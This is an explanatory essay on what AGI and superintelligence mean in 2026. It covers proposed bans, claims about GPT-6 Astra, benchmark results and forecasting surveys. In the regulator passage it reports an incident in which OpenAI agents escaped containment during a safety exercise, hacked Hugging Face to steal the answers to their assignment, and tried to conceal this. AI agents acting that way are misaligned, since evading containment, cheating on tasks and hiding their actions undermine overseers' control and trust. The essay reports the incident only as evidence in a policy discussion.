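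Notice means that people can tell in advance what the law forbids. In 1926 the US Supreme Court held that a law is too vague if people "of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning", and courts are strictest about this when the penalty is prison. Notice is difficult to give for AGI because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Under the Sanders–Casar summary, a company might commit the crime of developing superintelligence before it could know that it had. A threshold for training compute is a crude substitute for one based on capability, but a company can calculate before training whether it will cross it.

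The advocacy group ARI (2026) has already complained about the absence of notice, writing in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models on "unspecified criteria". A company that doesn't know the criteria can't know what to fix.

Sanders and Casar compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits the scale of the danger but not the evidence prosecutors would have. Inspectors can identify enriched uranium with instruments, and physicists don't dispute the result. Nobody can safely test directly whether a system could disempower humanity, so prosecutors would have to infer it from smaller experiments. In a criminal trial, 12 jurors would also have to agree beyond reasonable doubt that the system matched human cognition across a broad range of tasks.

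Lawmakers might still have reason to prefer a vague ban. If superintelligence could kill everyone, they may want companies to stay far from building it, and companies unsure of exactly what is illegal would be more likely to keep their distance. But courts often read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favor, so a vague ban could be narrower than its sponsors intended. It might also deter a bold company with good lawyers less than a cautious one.

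### GPT-6 Astra before a regulator

Suppose Congress attached a duty to the Hawley–Blumenthal definition, and an official had to decide whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was superintelligent.

The first characteristic is effective autonomy over "long stretches of time". The official would have to decide whether that means an afternoon or a month, and how often a system may fail and still be effective. She would also have to decide which setup to judge, because Astra scored far higher on ARC Prize's games when OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. The words "can easily be modified" suggest that the higher score counts, but the change may be easy only for OpenAI.

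For the second, she would need a list of domains and a group of humans to compare the system with. The invented system in the ten-task example beat the median skilled adult on eight tasks but had a poor memory. Eight out of ten is "most", but learning is mentioned by name in the bill, and she might think memory is so central to learning that failing at it disqualifies the system.

The third characteristic is the hardest to judge. The official might cite an incident that Sanders mentioned when he announced his ban. Axios reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done. The agents evaded human control, but the bill requires a capacity to do so by *modifying or enhancing their own functions*, which stealing answers from another company does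 not demonstrate. However, the system need only "potentially" have this capacity, and a model that can write software could presumably help to rewrite its own. The official would also have to decide how much an incident with one set of agents proves about Astra.

She could defend either verdict. The Sanders–Casar summary would make the decision easier, but more awkward for the sponsors. Their performance test requires neither autonomy nor self-modification, and "a broad range" of tasks can be fewer than "most". Astra would very probably qualify, and so might several older models that people use every day. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the aim is to stop companies from building machines "humans cannot control", but a system could pass the performance test and still be controllable.

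### Why "reasonable" works

Lawyers might reply that the same argument would count against much existing law, which is full of terms that no one can define precisely. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example was a rule against vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but roller skates and toy cars are doubtful, and no drafter can foresee every such case. Hart called this "open texture" and thought it was often an advantage because officials could settle new cases as they came up.

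Negligence law shows how this works with new technology. In a 1932 case, two tugboats had lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court still found these owners negligent, because the precaution was sensible and available, and a whole industry could be slow to adopt it. After the ruling, every tug owner knew they could be liable for not supplying a radio, and no legislature had to write a rule about it.

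Some of the AI proposals rely on this kind of reasoning. Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a "duty of care", according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a phrase that courts have been interpreting for generations. The FRONTIER Act's July text would require the largest developers to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". This means that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. In its simplest form, the test is

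expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × size of the loss

If a model would bring expected benefits of $20 billion and the possible loss is $1 trillion, the test turns on the probability. An assessor who puts it at 1 percent gets an expected loss of $10 billion and passes the model. One who puts it at 3 percent gets $30 billion and fails it. (The figures are invented, but estimates of AI risk easily differ by a factor of three.)

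So this standard is at least as debatable as AGI. It is more workable, though, because the bill provides for federally licensed assessors to apply it. To get a license, they would have to submit their benchmarks and methods for approval. They could lose it if models they had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, or if new technology made their methods obsolete.

AGI has no comparable institutions. Neither Musk's suit nor the panel in OpenAI's contract produced a ruling on whether any model was AGI, and AI researchers share no standard that a court could borrow. Judges could work out what "reasonable" means over many cases, because accidents keep happening and a later decision can correct a bad one. If AGI is a threshold that the world crosses once, there may be one important case and no earlier ones to guide it.

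That last difficulty would shrink if officials had to rate every new frontier model against the same definition. Deciding many cases, most of them easy, might give them a usable standard for the hard ones within a few years. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could do this work, but they would be testing whether models are safe to deploy. A long record of which models can help build a weapon wouldn't show which ones can do what a human can.

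## The 2026 claims that AGI has arrived

Lawmakers mostly avoided having to decide whether any model is AGI, but several people answered publicly in 2026. In February, four academics argued in *Nature* that current language models qualified. In September, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia, which had sold OpenAI the chips, said much the same about a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Only the academics explained what they meant by general intelligence.

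### The argument in *Nature*

In their comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answer yes. They use a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think clear cases are enough to reason from, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

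Chen and his coauthors mainly argue that fairness requires holding machines to the same standard as people. People infer each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head to check for understanding, even though every human is ignorant of most subjects. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans ever achieve. Chen and his coauthors judged that the best language models had reached the first two.

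They answer most objections by comparing models with people. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. They accept that models need far more text than a child does, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. When the objection is that models have no bodies, they cite Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

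The reply about bodies is the weakest. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, points out that the starting definition is based on what humans can do. If controlling a body is one of those abilities, requiring it can't be an "anthropocentric bias". Chen and his coauthors could say that the phrase "almost all" tasks leaves room for exceptions, but then they would have to decide how many. DeepMind's levels have the same problem with "most".

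The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the comparison with judging other people. In principle, an enormous table listing a good reply to every possible message could pass any typed test without being intelligent. When people judge a stranger to be intelligent, they also know that a human brain produced the answers. Similarly, shoppers can recognize fruit at a glance unless they know that someone has been stocking shops with convincing imitations. Maudlin therefore thinks that knowing how a machine was built is relevant evidence, not bias. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the *Nature* argument to functionalism, a theory that philosophers were debating long before language models existed. It holds that having a mind is a matter of what a system does.

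In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and his coauthors of changing the meaning of AGI. They argue that the term has always required flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, which high benchmark scores don't show. Their best evidence is a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. A test that recorded only the final ratings would not have shown this difference.

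The critics also cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. This is much weaker evidence, because companies might be slow to adopt even a fully general system. It is also an odd choice, because they complain in the same article that others have redefined AGI in economic terms.

General intelligence and AGI may also be different things. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and his coauthors switch from one term to the other. An ordinary person has general intelligence but doesn't outperform humans at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's charter requires of AGI. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument in *Nature* and still think that AGI, as the charter defines it, was years away.

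### Brockman, Huang and Altman

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. According to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report from the same briefing in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A year earlier, a formal declaration could have cost Microsoft money, so he would have had to be more careful.

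Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize as the arrival of AGI, but it hadn't happened like that. He thought that Astra, or the model just before or after it, would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted that "AGI has arrived" (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). It was his second such declaration of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). His September post didn't mention exams, though in 2024 he had said that AI might reach AGI within five years if that meant passing almost any exam designed for humans (Wu, 2026, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, roughly "What would it take for AGI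 to have really arrived?").

The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) says that Brockman, unlike Huang, was relying on a definition, OpenAI's phrase "systems generally smarter than humans". That phrase specifies no tasks or test, and it differs from the wording of OpenAI's charter. The charter's definition refers to economically valuable work, which suggests a test, because OpenAI has its own benchmark of such work, GDPval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials gave no GDPval score.

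Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less enthusiastic about the word. Wu reports that Altman called AGI extremely ill-defined shortly before the release and nearly dismissed it as an irrelevant marketing term. On an earlier podcast, quoted by Windows Central, he had said of AGI that "we never defined that". Yet he kept using the word. On August 30 the Japanese outlet Ledge.ai reported, in *OpenAIアルトマンCEO、年末までに「AGIと呼べる」内部システムを持つ見通し* (2026), that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system it could call AGI by the end of the year. This suggests that he didn't think Astra qualified, although the company's president, who had presumably seen the same test results, said four days later that AGI was probably here.

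### One model, many tests

The AGI Society, which is linked to a long-running research conference on AGI, tried to supply the missing tests. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on September 10, 2026, compares what is known about Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. It includes the following results.

| Test | What it involves | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
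| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a command line | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions, with tools allowed | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| Turing's imitation game | Passing for a human in conversation | None; evidence from earlier GPT models |
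| Lovelace Test | Creating something its designers can't explain | None; evidence from earlier GPT models |

None of the percentages has a threshold above which a system counts as AGI. They also can't be averaged into a meaningful overall score, because 41 percent on office workflows may be harder or easier to reach than 97 percent in mathematics.

The AGI Society adds that nobody has evaluated Astra directly on several other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. For example, a researcher could run the imitation game on Astra within weeks. The Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, requires a robot, so the result would depend on the robot as well as the model. Nils Nilsson's employment test is whether AI can do the jobs people ordinarily do, which might take years of observation to determine.

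People can also mistake evidence about one system for evidence about another. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the solution, and Astra then formalized and checked it. The AGI Society says that abilities spread across several systems don't necessarily belong to any one of them.

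Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Marcus pointed to a bet in which he and Miles Brundage had agreed that AI completing eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Forrester complains that several of these tasks call for something closer to superintelligence. Marcus also coauthored *A Definition of AGI*, with its ten psychological domains. One of the leading skeptics has therefore endorsed two tests, and a system could pass one without passing the other.

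### What ARC Prize would and wouldn't conclude

Astra's score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 did the most to make the claims that AGI had arrived seem plausible. Astra achieved it using OpenAI's software, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning. In that set-up, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to continue to distinguish people from machines.

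According to ARC Prize, this set-up shows what a model can do with the software its maker designed for it. ARC Prize uses its standard set-up, in which Astra had only its visible notes and scored 62.7 percent, to compare models from different companies on equal terms. Both are fair tests, but ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up, so by that criterion the lower score is the relevant one.

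It also warned that even a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The score was no longer unusual by mid-November, when ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. Anyone who took 99.9 percent as proof of AGI in September would have had to say by November that Google had it too, and probably Anthropic. ARC Prize is now working out how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself. This fits its stated aim, which has always been to measure the gap that remains between AI and AGI, though it may look like moving the goalposts. On this approach, AGI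 arrives when test designers can no longer find anything that people learn more efficiently than machines. Nobody will be able to date that moment exactly, because a designer might find a new gap later.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about what counts

More testing could settle some of these disagreements. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models become unreliable when a task changes slightly, which experimenters can test by changing the task. OpenAI could also publish a GDPval score. Even the existing numbers were uncertain for a few hours, because OpenAI altered five figures in its launch post after publication, according to a *Fortune* finding relayed by The Next Web. The post's figure for Astra's hallucination rate, the share of answers in which it makes something up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back.

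Other disagreements would remain even if everyone had perfect data. Nobody disputes either ARC-AGI-3 score, but people differ over whether the software that preserves Astra's reasoning is part of the system they are judging. Joscha Bach and the four *Nature* authors agree that language models read far more than any person. Bach thinks this shows that the models aren't truly intelligent, while the *Nature* authors think it is irrelevant. No test score would persuade Maudlin, because he wants to know how a system produces its answers.

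A few disputes involve both evidence and definitions. Ben Goertzel says that Astra lacks a creative spark. Researchers could test this by asking Astra for original theories and having experts judge them without knowing who wrote them, but the experts would first have to agree on what counts as original.

### One claim under six approaches

In June 2026, before Astra's release, J. E. Aguilera Briones examined a typical claim of this kind in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, namely that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones sorted definitions of AGI into five families by the achievement each one treats as the thing to measure, and added a sixth, "deflationary" position that rejects the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI.

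| Approach | What it measures | Is the claim certified? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well a system does tasks | Yes |
| Economic | Whether AI replaces human labor | Undecided without evidence of replacement |
| Capability ontology | A system's place in a classification of abilities | No |
| Psychometric | A profile of mental abilities | No |
| Skill acquisition | How efficiently a system learns new skills | No |
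| Deflationary | Nothing | Refuses to answer |

The claim sounds stronger than it is because it uses the "well-educated adult" standard from *A Definition of AGI* but applies it only to "many cognitive tasks", so a system can fail some tasks and still qualify. *A Definition of AGI* requires full marks in every domain. GPT-5 beat most adults at mathematics but scored zero on storing long-term memories, so it could satisfy the claim without coming close to meeting the paper's definition.

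The table is a demonstration and can't show how researchers in general would judge the claim. Aguilera Briones alone chose, scored and applied the definitions, and says other people still need to repeat the exercise independently. The evidence is also out of date. It comes from 2024 and 2025, when the best entry in ARC Prize's competition solved only 24 percent of the private puzzles, which made "no" an easy verdict for the skill-acquisition family. That verdict may still hold, since ARC Prize, which belongs to that family, declined to call Astra AGI even after Astra had nearly completed the newest games.

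### Two thresholds still ahead

Two founders of Google DeepMind also put AGI in the future, though each uses a different threshold. Shane Legg defines "Minimal AGI" as an AI agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In late November 2026 he gave it a provisional 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He evidently didn't think Astra had settled whether AGI had arrived.

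Demis Hassabis defines AGI more strictly, as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that he expects it within two to three years. He has suggested training a system only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

Almost no human could pass that test. Chen and his coauthors would say it demands superintelligence, because they compare a machine with individual people, none of whom can do everything. Hassabis compares the machine with what human minds have achieved collectively, including Einstein's. "Human-level" can mean either, and the two readings give very different thresholds.

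A system couldn't pass the 1911 test by memorizing the answer, provided nothing written later slipped into its training data. Astra can't take the test because its training data includes many accounts of general relativity. A laboratory would have to train a new system on the much smaller amount of text that existed in 1911, so a failure might be due to a lack of data rather than a weakness in the method. A system that passed would have shown genius in physics, but might still be unable to run an office.

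### Driving to the Bay Area

Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, has compared AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area. "The Bay Area" is a clear destination for a driver setting out from the other side of the country, but it is vague close up because it covers many towns and has no sharp edge. On this view, people should expect arguments like those of 2026 as they get close to AGI, and these arguments don't show that the word was useless earlier.

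Others think the concept was never coherent and that improvements in AI have only made this clearer. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, told Science Friday that she isn't fond of the term because it is so ill-defined. The term also implies that humans have general intelligence, but she thinks they have specific kinds of intelligence suited to their environments, in which case "as general as a human" would not define a goal for AI.

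Both views predict growing dispute, so its growth can't show which is right, but they predict different kinds of dispute. If Irving is right, people should mostly disagree about how far AI must advance along the same path to count as AGI, and the disagreement should fade as AI advances further. If the concept is incoherent, people should have different criteria for AGI, and better models won't necessarily bring them closer to agreement.

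Some of the evidence fits Irving's view very well. Brockman was unsure whether the threshold was the last model, the current one or the next. Blaise Agüera y Arcas says AGI arrived with the early language models, while Hassabis forecasts it by about 2029. Those dates look close together from 2002, when Goertzel was looking for a title for his book.

But a successor to Astra that did everything better would bring AI no closer to Bach's destination if the improvement came from reading ten times as much text. Maudlin also asks for something that higher scores can't provide. And while a driver's distance from the Bay Area is a single number, Astra's progress varies by task. It has almost finished the hardest mathematics benchmark but fails most of the office workflows.

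Irving's comparison therefore works for people who differ only over how much performance is enough. It works less well for Bach and Maudlin, who agreed with everyone else at first because any approach to AGI had to move beyond programs that could only play chess. But the opposing view goes too far if it means that "AGI" never referred to anything. Most of the people quoted here would probably accept as AGI a robot that learned as quickly as a child, could do any job and rediscovered general relativity, though Maudlin would still ask how it worked.

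When AI systems are close to AGI, people need more specific milestones than "AGI", such as completing eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks or solving ARC-AGI-3 with only the system's visible notes.

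## Forecasting studies: what changes when the definition changes, and what remains when it is fixed

When Joscha Bach and Demis Hassabis disagree about AGI, they may disagree about what the word means, how fast AI is improving, or both. Surveys can help separate the two. A researcher can ask similar groups of people about two different definitions and see how much the forecast dates change, or ask people from different fields about the same description and see how much their dates still differ.

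### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The researchers worded their question about AI that outperforms people across the board in two ways, one about tasks and one about occupations, and gave the two versions to different random subsets of respondents. They got 1,714 usable answers about tasks and 774 about occupations.

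| | High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Full automation of labor (FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | "all occupations are fully automatable", so that for any of them "machines could be built" that do it better and more cheaply than people |
| What to ignore | Aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as acceptance as a jury member | The same aspects of occupations |
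| Use or ability | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | "Think feasibility, not adoption" |
| 10 percent chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50 percent chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

These dates record what researchers thought a year after ChatGPT came out and shouldn't be read as current forecasts. They already differed a good deal from the even-odds years in the earlier surveys, which were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for FAOL in 2022, and 2061 and 2138 in 2016. But in all three surveys, the even-odds year for FAOL was more than 60 years after the one for HLMI.

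Both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and FAOL requires only that the machines *could* be built, not that they have replaced everyone. The wording therefore rules out the decades employers might need to adopt the machines as an explanation for the difference. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction and answered a question about adoption instead.

The gap is also in the wrong direction. A stricter milestone normally comes later, and HLMI is at least as strict as FAOL. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, they can do every task in a surgeon's job. That presumably includes combining the tasks, since surgeons do that at work too, and it is hard to see what would be left of the job. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but the respondents put it 69 years later. They even gave later dates for automating two single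 occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, than for HLMI, which already covers every task in both.

Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But the groups were chosen at random, so they should have held much the same beliefs about AI. The inconsistency is that similar beliefs produced different forecasts when the question changed.

### What might explain the gap

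Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. They point out that the questions differed in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". And before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated.

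The assumption about science can't explain much. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) includes the raw answers before any curve-fitting, so this can be checked. Half of the respondents named a year for each probability, and the other half named a probability for each year.

| Median answer | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
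| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

Suppose a typical respondent thinks that HLMI has a 50 percent chance within 40 years if science isn't disrupted, and that there is a probability *q* of disruption. Even if disruption would rule HLMI out completely, the overall chance is

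(1 − q) × 50%

FAOL should be at least this likely, especially with ten extra years. For it to have only a 10 percent chance, *q* would have to be at least 80 percent. This estimate is rough because medians from two groups don't combine exactly. Few respondents can have thought a disaster that likely, since the median probability they gave for an extremely bad long-run outcome of HLMI, such as human extinction, was 5 percent.

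The questions about particular occupations are a more likely explanation. A person who has just tried to imagine a machine surgeon, and then the hardest job of all to automate, will have difficult cases in mind. "Every task" may instead bring to mind short, separate exercises like those in a benchmark. When respondents named jobs likely to be among the last automated, they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, a field that includes their own profession. But this explanation remains a guess, because the survey changed the unit, the assumption and the lead-in questions together. A survey could test it by asking about HLMI after the same questions about occupations.

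An older survey suggests that not every change of wording matters. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compared respondents who saw a "high-level" definition of machine intelligence with others who saw a "human-level" one. The first group expected a somewhat less favorable impact on society, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14, with 373 respondents). Because the estimate was imprecise, this is only weak evidence that the wording had no effect. The comparison also concerns how good the impact would be, not when it would come.

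### Asking for a year or for a probability

The format of the question changed the forecast for the same milestone, HLMI, by 17 years between random halves of the sample. People asked to name years gave HLMI even odds by 2040, 17 years ahead. For those asked to name probabilities, the fitted curve reached 50 percent in 2057, 34 years ahead.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears in the raw answers for both formats, so the format didn't cause it. But the exact year 2116 deserves little weight. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Respondents who gave probabilities for FAOL did so only for dates up to 50 years away, and their median probability at 50 years was 10 percent, so the point where their curves reach 50 percent is an extrapolation.

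Adamczewski treats the two definitions as two framings of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. He takes the median across respondents instead of the mean, which changes the numbers a lot, though he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. The result is a 20 percent chance that AI could automate all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103.

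One could object that 2073 isn't a forecast of anything, because nobody answered a question about "tasks or occupations", and averaging two inconsistent answers doesn't show which is closer to what people believe. He replies that the survey already pools answers given as years with answers given as probabilities, although those conflict too. If conflicting framings should never be averaged, the 2047 date must also be discarded.

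He also had a practical reason. Of the first 20 articles he found citing the 2023 results, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates, and none gave only the FAOL date. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that most readers who have heard what "AI researchers expect" have heard the earlier of two dates that the researchers gave for nearly the same thing.

### Several professions, one set of scenarios

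Many people think that engineers expect AI to change everything soon and that economists don't. If the two groups mean different things by advanced AI, a shared description should bring their forecasts closer together. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gave the same description to 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

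It never asked when AGI would arrive. Instead, it described three states that AI might have reached by the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or days |
| Software | Handles half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Handles almost all jobs that take five days | Surpasses all freelance software engineers |
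| Robots | Can unload dishwashers in some homes | Do dishes as fast as people, while robotaxis drive anywhere people can | Can help in any home or factory in the world |

As in the 2023 survey, the scenarios described AI's abilities. The instructions said that regulation, social norms or technical difficulties might delay real use, and that an ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. Respondents gave a probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best overall match. They then forecast the US economy twice, first including all their uncertainty about AI, and then assuming that a particular scenario had come true.

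| Median forecast, except first column (average) | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Annual growth around 2050 | Growth if progress is rapid | Labor force participation in 2050 | Participation if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
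| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists were almost exactly as likely as the AI specialists to expect at least moderate progress. They gave the rapid scenario 14 percent on average, while the superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent. So at least in this sample, economists forecast ordinary growth for some reason other than expecting AI to stall.

They forecast it because they don't expect even very capable AI to raise growth much. In their median forecasts for 2050, growth is 2.0 percent after slow progress, 2.8 after moderate and 3.5 after rapid. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

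0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 ≈ 2.6%

which is close to the 2.5 percent they gave when asked directly. If they all became certain of rapid progress, their forecast would rise by only one percentage point. Productivity in that scenario would grow by 2.5 percent a year, up from about 1 percent now, which falls short of the tripling that Brynjolfsson and his coauthors require for transformative AI. Many people would call the AI in the rapid scenario AGI, and the median economist doesn't expect it to be transformative in that sense.

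The economists' written reasons concern what happens after the AI exists. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the study, reports that some recalled that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others cited an aging population, trade wars, or the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. Respondents who forecast the highest growth expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles, and some of them doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure.

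Labor force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and it was about 62 percent during the survey. Much of the expected fall is due to aging. To isolate the effect of AI, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' forecasts for 2050 after slow AI progress (59.2 percent) and after rapid progress (55.0 percent). The difference of 4.2 points is roughly 11 million people in today's adult population, which they round to 10 million. They caution that worlds with slow and rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too.

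### Do people disagree about AI or about its effects?

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues find the opposite. They imagine picking an expert at random, then a scenario according to that expert's probabilities, then an outcome from the range that the expert considers possible. They divide the variance in that outcome among four sources. For economists and AI specialists combined, the shares are as follows:

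| Source of variation | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Labor force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert's uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 79.1% | 69.1% | 44.7% |
| Disagreement between experts about the outcome in a given scenario | 15.5% | 26.3% | 51.5% |
| Each expert's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.1% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Disagreement between experts about which scenario will happen | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

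Most of the variation in growth forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between experts. The experts' disagreement is far more about AI's economic effects than about the pace of AI progress, by a ratio of nearly 90 to 1 for growth in 2050.

That ratio is less general than it looks. The last row of the table is equal to

(average growth with rapid AI − average growth without it)² × variance of the experts' probabilities for rapid AI

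as a share of the total. If the experts think rapid AI would add about one point to growth, it hardly matters whether they give it 5 percent or 25 percent. If they thought it would raise growth from 3 percent to 30, the difference would be 27 points and its square 729, so the same disagreement about probabilities would contribute hundreds of times as much variance. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect explosive growth and wrong about this sample. The analysis also treats growth forecasts above 10 percent as if they were 10 percent, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating. This is sensible for most purposes, but it removes much of the difference between people who expect a boom and people who expect an explosion.

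The row about economic effects probably also includes some disagreement about AI, because the scenarios stop at 2030. Two experts who both assume rapid progress until then may expect very different AI capabilities in 2045, and the method counts the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. The forecasts for 2030 largely avoid this problem, but they cover average growth over the preceding five years, and the most capable AI might have existed for only a few months of that period.

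The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it misclassifies disagreement between those two, but this matters less. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17 to 60 percent. Their median growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress differ by only 0.8 percentage points, so that range changes expected growth by about 0.4 points at most.

### Did the shared description bring the groups together?

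The groups' answers are close, but the study can't show that the scenarios are the reason. Testing this would require giving the descriptions to half of the economists and half of the AI specialists, asking the rest about "AGI" with no definition, and checking whether the two professions were further apart in the second half. The 2023 survey varied the wording but only within one profession, while Karger and colleagues surveyed several professions with the same wording.

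A few dozen volunteers also may not represent their professions. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 147, about 3 percent, completed the survey. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and continent changed the results little, but there were too few AI specialists to do the same for them. Company leaders who publicly predict AGI within a few years may well differ from the 27 industry employees who gave the survey eight hours.

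Even a long description leaves room for interpretation. If someone expects superb software and clumsy robots by 2030, the best match could be the moderate or the rapid scenario, depending on how much weight they give to robots. Respondents had to choose anyway, so two people with identical expectations could give different probabilities.

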